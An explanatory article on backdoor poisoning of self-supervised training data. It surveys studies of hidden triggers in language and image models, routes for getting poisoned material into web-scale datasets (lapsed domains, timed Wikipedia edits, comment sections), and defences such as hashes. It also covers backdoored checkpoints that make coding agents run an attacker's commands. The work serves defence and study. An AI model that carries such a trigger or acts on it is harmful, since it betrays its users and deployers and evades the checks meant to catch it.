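# Backdoor poisoning of self-supervised training data: how a few injected examples install hidden triggers

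## Self-supervised training and what a hidden trigger is

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to make a language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) produce gibberish whenever its input contained a chosen string of text. Without that string, the model wrote coherent text.

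This kind of behaviour is called a backdoor. The model has learned to produce it only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In backdoor poisoning, an attacker plants or alters some training examples, called poisoned examples, so that the model learns to connect the trigger with a target behaviour. Here the target behaviour was gibberish, which the researchers chose because they could measure it during training. In other experiments, it is a wrong label for an image or compliance with a request the model would otherwise refuse.

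### Learning from data without labels

In supervised learning, a person labels each training example with the right answer, such as "stop sign" for a photograph of one. Self-supervised learning doesn't need these human labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as learning that generates implicit labels from unstructured data. Developers use it mainly for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent, relies more on examples that people have written or judged.

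Training without labels saves a lot of money, but it also means that nobody looks at the data. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* that inspecting images by hand costs about as much as labelling them. They were sure that nobody had checked the one billion public Instagram images used to train one well-known vision model.

Backdoor research has concentrated on three training objectives. The simplest to picture uses images alone. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, take a batch of $N$ images and alter each one twice at random, by cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it, which gives $2N$ views. An encoder, a network that turns each view into a list of numbers called an embedding, then learns to give similar embeddings to two views of the same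 image and dissimilar ones to views of different images. This is contrastive learning. For two views $i$ and $j$ of one image, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the embeddings of the two views after passing through a small extra network, which the researchers discard when training ends. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ is positive and sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The sum runs over all $2N$ views except $i$, so the fraction compares the true partner with every candidate in the batch.

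For example, a batch of two images has four views. With $\tau = 0.5$, if a view has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of the other two views, the fraction is about 0.71 and the loss is about 0.34. If the view is equally similar to all three other views, the fraction is one third and the loss rises to about 1.10.

Nothing in the formula refers to what the image shows. Any feature that two views share and other images lack will lower the loss, even if a person would think it irrelevant. The researchers suspected one such shortcut in their own experiments. Crops of a single photograph tend to have similar colours, so a network could match them by colour and learn little else. To prevent this, they distort the colours. A patch an attacker pasted onto an image could also offer a shortcut.

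Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, match images to captions instead. Their model, CLIP, learned from 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. It has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, whose embeddings share one space. In a batch of $N$ pairs, training pulls the $N$ real pairings together and pushes the $N^2 - N$ wrong ones apart. The image-to-caption half of the loss, which appears as an explicit formula in *VeCLIP* (2023), a later paper on improving the captions, is in slightly simpler notation

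$$L_I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x_i), g(y_i))/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x_i), g(y_k))/\tau)}$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th image in the batch, $y_i$ is its own caption, and $y_k$ runs over all the captions in the batch. The other half, $L_T$, starts from each caption and looks for its image. The full loss is the average, $(L_I + L_T)/2$. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

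Researchers disagree about what to call training on captioned images, and have described closely related methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. People wrote the captions for their own web pages, and no annotator checks that a caption fits its picture. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, treat models like CLIP as self-supervised. That grouping seems right for poisoning, because an attacker can write a caption as easily as anyone else.

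Other developers usually build on a trained encoder by training a downstream classifier on its embeddings, using a modest number of labelled images for their own task. With CLIP, they can also skip this step and compare an image's embedding with the embeddings of written descriptions of each class. This is called zero-shot classification.

Language models learn from text. Software splits each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from those before it. The document itself supplies the answer. For a document of $T$ tokens the loss, averaged per token as in *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), is

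$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a token assigned probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. It is low for predictable text and very high for random tokens, and Souly and colleagues used it to detect gibberish.

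Minimising this loss fits the model to the distribution of the whole corpus, including its biases (*PretrainRL*, 2026). A pattern that an attacker has planted is part of that distribution, so learning it lowers the loss just as learning a rule of grammar does.

### How a backdoor differs from other attacks

Backdoor poisoning began with supervised image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to recognise US traffic signs, using data that included pictures of stop signs with a small sticker, labelled as speed-limit signs. With each of the three sticker designs they tried, the network classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. With one design, accuracy fell much more on ordinary speed-limit signs, from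 88.3% to 76.3%.

Older poisoning attacks mostly aimed to make a model worse for everyone, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning. In one early case, researchers trained a spam filter on emails labeled as spam but full of words from legitimate mail, until it began to block legitimate mail too. The model's operators can usually see this kind of damage in their routine accuracy figures, whereas a backdoor leaves those figures largely unchanged.

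Targeted poisoning is less conspicuous, since the attacker makes the model misclassify only one input or a handful. In Carlini and Terzis's notation, a targeted attacker wants one particular image $x'$ to receive a false label $y'$, while a backdoor attacker wants $y'$ for $x \oplus bd$, meaning any image $x$ with the patch $bd$ pasted on it. The backdoor is more flexible because the attacker need not know in advance which images will matter.

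Prompt injection acts on a model already in use by inserting instructions into text the model reads, such as a user's message or a web page that an assistant has opened. It works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so the effect goes away once the inserted text is removed from the input. A backdoor is stored in the parameters, so it remains even if the poisoned web page is deleted after training.

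### The usual threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, controls and wants. Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker was a firm hired to train the user's model, and that it could change the learning settings or even write the parameters by hand. Later that year, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. This attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training set, and could only add a few examples to the training data of a face-recognition system. Adding about 50 examples to some 600,000 clean ones gave a success rate above 90%.

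They had in mind an insider on the team that collects the data, but an attacker can poison a model trained on the web without one. In 2021, Saha and colleagues applied the idea to encoders trained only on images, and Carlini and Terzis applied it to models trained on images and captions. Saha and colleagues assume an attacker who posts altered images on the web and waits for someone to scrape them.

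In the usual threat model for this work, the attacker can add a limited number of training examples and choose their content. The attacker cannot change the training code, its settings, post-training or downstream classifiers. The attacker also cannot choose when the poisoned examples appear during training; in their main experiments, Souly and colleagues scattered them at random through the data. Once the model is finished, the attacker can only try to get the trigger into an input.

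Poisoning is harder when the attacker doesn't control the labels. An attacker targeting a supervised classifier can give the poisoned image a false label. Carlini and Terzis note that with a contrastive encoder, the attacker can only try to shift an image's embedding and hope that a classifier someone else builds later will misclassify the image.

This threat model favors the attacker in one respect, though, because it assumes that the poisoned examples get into the training data and remain after any filtering. An experiment under it can measure what a given number of poisoned examples does, but not how likely an attacker is to get that many in.

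### Measuring an attack

Chen, Liu and colleagues define the attack success rate as a probability:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr\left[f_\theta(x^b) = y^t\right]$$

In this formula, $f_\theta$ is the trained model (not CLIP's image encoder), $x^b$ is an input that contains the trigger, and $y^t$ is the label the attacker wants. Experimenters estimate the rate by running the model on many triggered inputs and counting how often the target behaviour appears. If 90 of 100 triggered images get the attacker's label, the rate is 90%.

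Researchers define success differently, so the percentages are not always comparable. In a second experiment, with a trigger meant to make a model switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues measured the share of triggered outputs that switched. For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and measured the share of models that misclassified the chosen image.

The companion measure is accuracy on clean inputs, which for a classifier means ordinary accuracy on test examples without the trigger. For the language-switching model, it was the share of untriggered outputs that stayed in the original language. This shows that the backdoor is dormant without the trigger but is only weak evidence of the model's general ability. Souly and colleagues also tested whether strings resembling the trigger activated the backdoor.

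An attacker needs both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate, and either is easy to get alone. A classifier that labels every image a speed-limit sign has a perfect attack success rate, but nobody would deploy it. An untouched classifier has excellent clean accuracy but no backdoor. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the user tests the delivered network on private examples and rejects it if accuracy falls below a set level.

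Two more numbers describe the size of an attack. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training data, and the poison share is the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. If a collection of one million images contains 100 poisoned ones, the count is 100 and the share is 0.01%. If the collection grows to 100 million and the attacker adds no more poisoned images, the count is still 100 but the share falls to 0.0001%.

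For text, researchers often measure the share of poisoned text in tokens, because documents vary so much in length. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That was 0.00016% of the training tokens of the 13-billion-parameter model. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, had much less training text, so the same documents made up 0.0035% of its tokens. An attacker would have to plant more documents as developers enlarged their training data if success depended on the share, but not if it depended on the number of documents.

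## How poisoned material gets into public training data

Souly and colleagues put their 250 poisoned documents directly into the training data. An outsider would have to publish material that a developer later collects. Most early poisoning research didn't study this step, and Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) thought this omission might explain why they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, they investigated whether an outsider could get material into such a dataset.

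### Links that change and pages anyone can edit

Many public image datasets are lists of links. The maintainer publishes each image's web address and caption, and anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images from the original websites. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion image-caption pairs, works this way. Its images would fill several hundred terabytes, and redistributing images can raise copyright and privacy problems.

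The images may change after publication even though the list doesn't. When the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, someone else can buy it and serve a different image at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new image with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

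Text datasets more often start from snapshots, which are saved copies of many pages. Wikipedia releases a snapshot of its English edition twice a month, and Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies a large part of the web, regularly releases its own. Later changes to the live pages don't affect a snapshot, so an attacker has to change a page before the curator copies it. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but if the curator copies a page before they do, the bad edit stays in that snapshot permanently. An attacker can time an edit to land just before the copy, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

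In both cases the attacker knows beforehand which pages the dataset will include. The attacker Saha and colleagues imagined had no such certainty.

### How much an outsider could change

Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets, three of celebrity faces and seven of captioned images, and found that each included images hosted on domains whose registration had lapsed. The share ranged from 0.29% in the main English part of LAION-5B, released in 2022, to 6.48% in a face dataset from 2010. Many of these domains were for sale, and for less than $60 a year an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets. That is about 41,000 of the 408 million images in LAION-400M, or about 75,000 of the 747 million in COYO-700M.

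Older datasets are more exposed because more of their links have lapsed, but new datasets are vulnerable too. When researchers checked COYO-700M on the day of its release, domains hosting 0.1% of its images could already be bought for less than $1,000 in total. The maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the dataset, long enough for some of the first websites to disappear.

This attack matters only if people are still downloading these datasets. To check, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error message instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They probably missed some, because they counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in a dataset.

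An attacker who buys a domain controls the images but not the captions, which the maintainer has already published. Carlini and Terzis had let their attacker write both, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether images alone were enough. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a CLIP-style model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image as the attacker wanted 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as sexually explicit, succeeded more than 90% of the time. Both attacks targeted single images and used no trigger, so they don't give a success rate for backdoors.

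An attacker could have poisoned an estimated 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia. Anyone can change nearly any article for a few minutes, but the estimate counts only edits that would still be in place when the snapshot copied the page. It assumes that the attacker makes one well-timed edit to every article. The researchers calculated it from 18 months of edit history and changed nothing on Wikipedia. Their assumptions about timing were cautious, but they left out limits on how fast one person can edit and the blocking of abusive accounts, and they didn't expect a real attacker to reach 6.5%. Smaller editions were often more exposed. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher estimate than English, and the highest was 25.3%.

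This matters more when Wikipedia makes up more of a model's training data. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts its share of documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset for language models, at 0.067%.

### Hashes, random order and delay

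Carlini and colleagues propose using cryptographic hashes to check images downloaded from lists of links. A hash function $H$ turns a file into a short code, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same code. The maintainer computes $h_i = H(x_i)$ for each image $x_i$ when first collecting it and publishes the code next to the link. A later user downloads $x_i'$ from that link and keeps it only if $H(x_i') = h_i$.

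Checking each image against its original hash stops split-view poisoning completely if the maintainer saved the image before anyone tampered with it, but it also rejects a lot of harmless data. Websites often resize, crop and re-encode their images, and each change produces a new hash. The researchers had the 3.3 million original images of Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset. In 2023, 2.9 million of these were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still available. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but they offer little protection here because attackers can construct altered images that pass them.

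The maintainers of six of the ten datasets (LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B, and two versions of Conceptual Captions) adopted the proposal and now publish hashes of the images. The researchers also added a hash check to the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests they logged, but users have to turn it on. Published hashes can go unchecked. Two of the face datasets already had them before the study, but nearly all the download tools people had written for those datasets did not check them.

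Publishing hashes with datasets hasn't become standard either. A later version of the study lists three large datasets released after the first version, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC. None came with hashes, and in each, lapsed domains hosted between 0.09% and 0.24% of the data.

Snapshots need a different remedy, because the harmful edit is already there when the curator makes the copy. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker wouldn't know when to edit. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism on the English edition, so the researchers estimate that 89.5% of articles would be safe from a single malicious edit if the copying took 24 hours. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back and apply corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to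 90%.

Both remedies depend on somebody noticing the edit, so they work less well for articles that few people watch, for languages with few moderators, and against changes that look fine to a human reader. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before publication, but the study doesn't record any change to the snapshots.

Common Crawl is harder to protect than either because it has no trusted original to compare against and nobody reviews changes to the web as a whole. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many separate websites, but they leave the details to future work.

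### Comment areas and what survives cleaning

Common Crawl also matters more than Wikipedia for current language models, since it supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues studied one way to get text into Common Crawl, through public comment areas, where a visitor's text becomes part of someone else's page.

A published comment reaches a training set only if it gets through crawling, text extraction and filtering. A crawler may skip the page or save it without the comment. Software then extracts the readable text from the page's code, discarding menus and other clutter and sometimes the comments too. Filters then drop pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or badly written. Developers built these filters to improve models, and most of what they remove is harmless, but they also remove any planted text on those pages. Counting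 only published comments would therefore greatly overestimate how many reach a model.

HALFLIFE, the method Graf and colleagues introduce, splits the question into three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

The first factor is the chance that an outsider could add text to a page drawn from the crawl. The second is the chance that the added text survives crawling and extraction, and the last is the chance that the page then passes the filters. Each factor covers only pages that got through the previous stage, so the researchers can multiply them.

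To estimate the first factor, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release for comment areas. To estimate the others, they replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the extraction software and filters used for Dolma 3. They posted nothing on live websites. The last column below shows their percentages applied to 100,000 crawled pages.

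| Stage | Share that gets through | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment area | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,440 |
| Page passes basic rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% | 700 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 280 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 130 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them, and the whole chain lets through about 0.13%. The planted comments seem to have made little difference. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed, and Graf and colleagues don't regard the gap as significant. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a short planted comment on a well-written page passes along with the page.

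The same method can also rule out a channel. Advertisers can place their own content on huge numbers of websites, but the researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in saved Common Crawl pages, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser and still found no advertiser's text in the part that a crawler would extract.

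Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison is a little misleading, since an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that level. More usefully, they calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 planted pages, the number from Souly and colleagues' experiment, into the final dataset. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do this with automated posting.

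It may be harder than that, because the 3.4% includes every page with a comment area, even if visitors need an account to post. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comments, only 23% accepted them without an account. If only those pages counted, and they survived cleaning at the same rate, the estimate would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%. Many websites also have spam filters or moderators that leave no trace in a saved page. Graf and colleagues tested only one set of filters, while commercial developers use their own, which could be stricter or looser.

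The figure of 250 also comes from Souly and colleagues' documents, which were far longer than a comment of 37.5 words. Graf and colleagues didn't test whether 250 short comments would install a trigger.

Some developers now also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tried this on pages that had already passed every filter. An artificial trigger string survived in only 6.7% of 300 documents, and random characters planted to teach a model to produce gibberish survived in 1.2% of 257. Claims that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3% of cases. Rewriting therefore seems to hinder backdoors with odd-looking triggers much more than it hinders ordinary misinformation.

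Because of this result, the researchers used product claims without any trigger to test the effect on models. They mixed the claims into the pretraining data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. When the claims made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model favoured the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons after pretraining, against 52.5% for a model trained on clean data. After post-training, the gap was less than three percentage points. The experiment suggests that comments could bias a model, at least before post-training. For hidden triggers, the study shows only that comments are a possible route into the training data.

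Developers and website owners could both make it harder to poison training data through comments. Developers could use extraction software that removes comments or filters them separately from the article. They could also compare versions of a page over time and treat newly added comments with more suspicion. Website owners could require accounts or limit how quickly one visitor can post.

### Datasets and models from third parties

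Developers usually prepare their post-training data in private (Hu, Hu and colleagues, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026), so it is harder for an outsider to reach than web pages. But many people who adapt a model for their own purposes download a ready-made dataset or a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the parameters of a model that someone else has trained.

In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Their account concerns post-training data, so it isn't evidence that an outsider can poison pretraining by putting text on the web.

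Three Microsoft researchers worked on both that post and a more technical study, *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). It describes a hypothetical attacker who takes an openly available model, trains it further on data that include poisoned examples, and publishes the result for others to download. The study tested two such models in three programs that let a model edit files and run commands. With the trigger present, the attack succeeded in up to 96.2% of tests. The poisoned models could also beat the clean ones on standard benchmarks, which would give people a reason to choose them.

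Their attacker chooses all the training data and controls the training process, much like the hired firm in Gu and colleagues' original experiment. The 96.2% figure therefore can't be applied to an attacker who can only post web pages and hope a developer collects them.

People who download models have some protection, but mostly against ordinary malware rather than backdoors learned in training. A model file can contain malware that runs as soon as someone opens it. Researchers have found such files on public model-sharing sites, according to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), and safer file formats and scanners now deal with many of them. Microsoft made the same distinction in February 2026, describing malware in a model file as a job for conventional scanning and a learned backdoor as a subtler challenge. A learned backdoor is part of the model's parameters, so it adds no code for a scanner to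 find. Syros and colleagues write that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of one.

Hashes help less here than they do for lists of images. A hash or digital signature can confirm that a file is the one its publisher released, but the publisher may have put the backdoor in it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, makes the more general point that records of origin improve transparency but don't establish that a model behaves safely.

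### Attempts and confirmed attacks

Carlini and colleagues also looked for split-view attacks already under way by searching for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions, where they could compare the images with the originals, only one domain hosting more than ten images fitted this pattern. Its new owner was a domain speculator who returned an advertisement for every image request. An exact comparison using hashes turned up two more candidates, but both domains still had the same owner. Their registrations had lapsed temporarily, and their images had been re-encoded.

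LAION-400M was harder to check because its makers had kept only embeddings of the original images. By August 2022, about 183 million of its 408 million images had changed enough for the researchers to count them as modified. They looked at a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. With so many harmless changes, they could easily have missed a small attack on domains outside the sample. The check covered only two datasets and did not examine Wikipedia edits or comments.

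Since then, people have openly tried to poison training data. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described an online movement, partly a protest, that wants to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. This is evidence that a growing number of people intend to poison training data. The movement's stated aim is to make models worse in general, which is availability poisoning, so the campaign could succeed without creating any hidden triggers.

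Showing that a poisoning attempt put a backdoor into a deployed model requires evidence that the planted material was in the training data and that the finished model reacts to the trigger. It also requires ruling out other causes, since language models sometimes respond strangely to unusual text that nobody planted. In a laboratory, researchers can train a second model without the poisoned examples and compare the two. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, and they usually can't inspect its training data either.

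None of the evidence described here meets that standard. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, calls poisoning of web-scale datasets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical", a judgement about what attackers could do. In November 2026, Microsoft reported that it hadn't seen a related technique used outside the laboratory (Kobie, 2026, *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*). That technique edits a model's parameters directly, so the finding has little bearing on poisoned data.

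The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. Banerjee notes in an August 2026 essay on protecting AI systems from tampering that poisoned examples can compromise a model's outputs without leaving obvious traces in the finished model. A successful attacker would also have good reason not to use the trigger until there was something to gain from it.

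## How image models trained without labels learn a trigger

Gu and colleagues could give their stickered stop signs false labels. When an encoder is trained on images alone, an attacker can only change how some of the images look, and the classifier later built on the encoder learns from correct labels. It isn't obvious how a coloured patch could then make the classifier predict "Rottweiler".

Saha and colleagues installed a trigger by pasting the same small square onto pictures of Rottweilers only. They used ImageNet-100, a set of about 130,000 photographs in 100 categories, and altered half of its Rottweiler pictures, about 650 images, or 0.5% of the data. They trained encoders on the whole set without labels, then trained a simple classifier on the embeddings using 1% of the images with their correct labels. They then pasted the square onto the test images and counted how many from other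 categories the classifier labeled as Rottweilers.

They tried this with six training methods. MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF pull together the embeddings of different views of an image. Jigsaw trains a network to reorder the shuffled pieces of an image, RotNet to recognise an image's rotation, and MAE to fill in hidden parts, all without comparing views.

With Rottweilers as the target, the classifier built on a poisoned MoCo v2 encoder mistook 458 marked images for Rottweilers, compared with 25 for a clean encoder. For BYOL the figures were 966 and 32. The attack failed on MSF, where the poisoned encoder led to 14 false positives and the clean one to 15. Poisoning still lowered MSF's accuracy on marked images from 53.9% to 38.8%, so the encoder had apparently learned something about the patch without associating it with Rottweilers.

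The researchers repeated the experiment with nine other categories, each with its own patch. The results varied widely.

| Training method | Average false positives on marked images | Range over ten categories | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 461 | 96 to 1,480 | 50% |
| BYOL | 1,442 | 289 to 3,682 | 62% |
| MSF | 830 | 14 to 2,520 | 60% |
| Jigsaw | 58 | 5 to 88 | 20% |
| RotNet | 63 | 13 to 154 | 20% |
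| MAE | 82 | 13 to 291 | 65% |

The test set had 4,950 images outside the target category, so the average attack success rate was about 9% for MoCo v2, 17% for MSF and 29% for BYOL. Zhang, Liu and colleagues later argued in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (2022) that counting false positives had made a weak attack look strong, and that the true rate was under 10%. Their criticism is fair for MoCo v2 but not for BYOL.

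### An easy feature that appears with one category

According to Saha and colleagues, the encoder learns to detect the patch because this is an easy way to match two views of the same image. Two random crops of a dog photograph can look quite different, with an ear in one and a paw in the other, but the patch is rigid and looks nearly the same in both. Because the patch appears only with Rottweilers, the encoder also learns to place images with the patch near Rottweilers. The classifier then learns from its clean labels to associate this region of the embedding space with the label "Rottweiler", and it gives that label to any image the patch moves there.

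If this explanation is right, the victim supplies the missing label, so giving the classifier more clean labels shouldn't help. When the experiment used ten times as many labelled images, average false positives rose to 606 for MoCo v2 and 1,872 for BYOL.

Two further tests support the explanation. In one, the researchers pasted a patch onto about 6,500 images chosen at random from all categories, ten times as many as before. Average accuracy on marked images fell only from 46.6% to 41.7%. The patch appeared with images from every category, so the model didn't learn to associate it with any particular one.

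The other test suggested that the attack depended on the patch appearing in both views of a poisoned image. When the researchers arranged for the patch to appear in only one view, average false positives for MoCo v2 dropped from 461 to 52. This result counts against the rival explanation that random cropping sometimes left the patch in only one view, and training matched it with a dog in the other.

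The failures with Jigsaw and RotNet also fit, but they are weaker evidence. Classifiers built on those encoders got only about 20% of clean images right, and an encoder that barely separates the categories can't easily tie a patch to one of them. MAE is a better comparison because it did well on clean images. But the researchers retrained the whole model on labelled images instead of just adding a classifier, which they acknowledge may have weakened the backdoor.

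### Mixing the trigger with the category

A patch is easy to crop out. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) replaced it with a faint pattern spread across the whole picture, which survives cropping and is hard to see. With 1% of the data poisoned, their attack, CTRL, succeeded 62% to 85% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, depending on the training method, and 20% to 39% of the time on ImageNet-100. In the same tests, the earlier patch attack reached 33% to 53% on CIFAR-10 and 6% to 10% on ImageNet-100. The patch attack did no better than chance when they always put the patch in the same corner.

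The success rate of at least 99% in the paper's abstract is for CIFAR-10 and requires a much stronger trigger at test time than in the poisoned training images.

Their explanation of why this works starts from a simplified model of the encoder $f$. Let $x$ be a clean picture from the target category, $r$ the trigger, and $x_*$ the picture with the trigger added. Suppose the embedding of the marked picture is a weighted mixture:

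$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the embedding. Training increases the similarity between the marked picture and a second view of it, $x_*^+$. Measuring similarity by the dot product and multiplying out gives

$$f(x_*)^\top f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\right]$$

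The first term compares the dog with itself, the second compares the trigger with itself, and the last compares the dog with the trigger. Raising the total therefore also pulls the dog and the trigger together. The last term's weight, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, is 0.25 when the dog and the trigger contribute equally and 0.09 when $\alpha$ is 0.1 or 0.9.

A theorem in the paper covers what happens at test time, when the attacker adds the trigger to a picture from some other category. Under standard assumptions about how well training has worked, the expected similarity between this picture and a clean one from the target category is at least

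$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small non-negative number. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02, the bound is about 0.09 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.8 at $\alpha = 0.9$, and slightly below zero at $\alpha = 0.99$. The two expressions peak in different places, but both rise and then fall. Real encoders mix features in this way only approximately, so the prediction needed testing.

To test this, the researchers increased the trigger's strength and measured how many of each marked test picture's 100 nearest neighbours in the embedding space came from the target category. That share rose from zero to 100% and then fell back to zero. The attack success rate rose and fell in the same way a little later. In a supervised attack with the same kind of trigger, success rose to about 100% and stayed there.

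This result suggests that the encoder must still detect the dog's features in a poisoned picture. The attack needs those features to connect the picture to other dogs, and the trigger's features to connect it to other marked pictures. The result is hard to explain if the encoder simply learns to detect the trigger, because a stronger trigger should then work at least as well.

A follow-up, *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023), gave more direct evidence by comparing supervised and contrastive backdoors on the same datasets. In the supervised models, poisoned pictures formed their own cluster, well away from clean pictures of the target category. Training loss also fell much faster on poisoned pictures than on clean ones, since a trigger is easier to learn than a category. In the contrastive models, the two groups overlapped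 heavily and their losses fell at about the same pace.

The researchers also cut off one contrastive encoder at different depths and trained a classifier on each shortened version. Accuracy on clean images rose from 64.5% with the shallowest version to 83.1% with the deepest, and the attack success rate rose from 15.2% to 86.4%. The encoder seems to build up its representations of the trigger and the category together, layer by layer.

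The trigger can also affect tasks the attacker did not plan for. In the CTRL study, when the classifier had no category for the target, it tended to assign pictures with the trigger to similar categories. If the target was "truck", it often classified them as buses, pickup trucks or trains.

### Matching the trigger directly with an object

Zhang and colleagues based their attack, CorruptEncoder, on the idea that Saha and colleagues' control seemed to rule out. Their poisoned pictures show an object from the target category and a separate patch against an unrelated background. Random cropping often puts the object in one view and the patch in the other, and training then teaches the model to represent the two similarly.

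The CorruptEncoder paper compared attacks that each poisoned 650 images, or 0.5% of ImageNet-100, with MoCo v2 as the encoder. CorruptEncoder succeeded on 96.2% of test images containing the trigger, CTRL on 28.8% and the original patch attack on 5.5%. On three other classification tasks, CorruptEncoder's success rate ranged from 72.1% to 89.9%.

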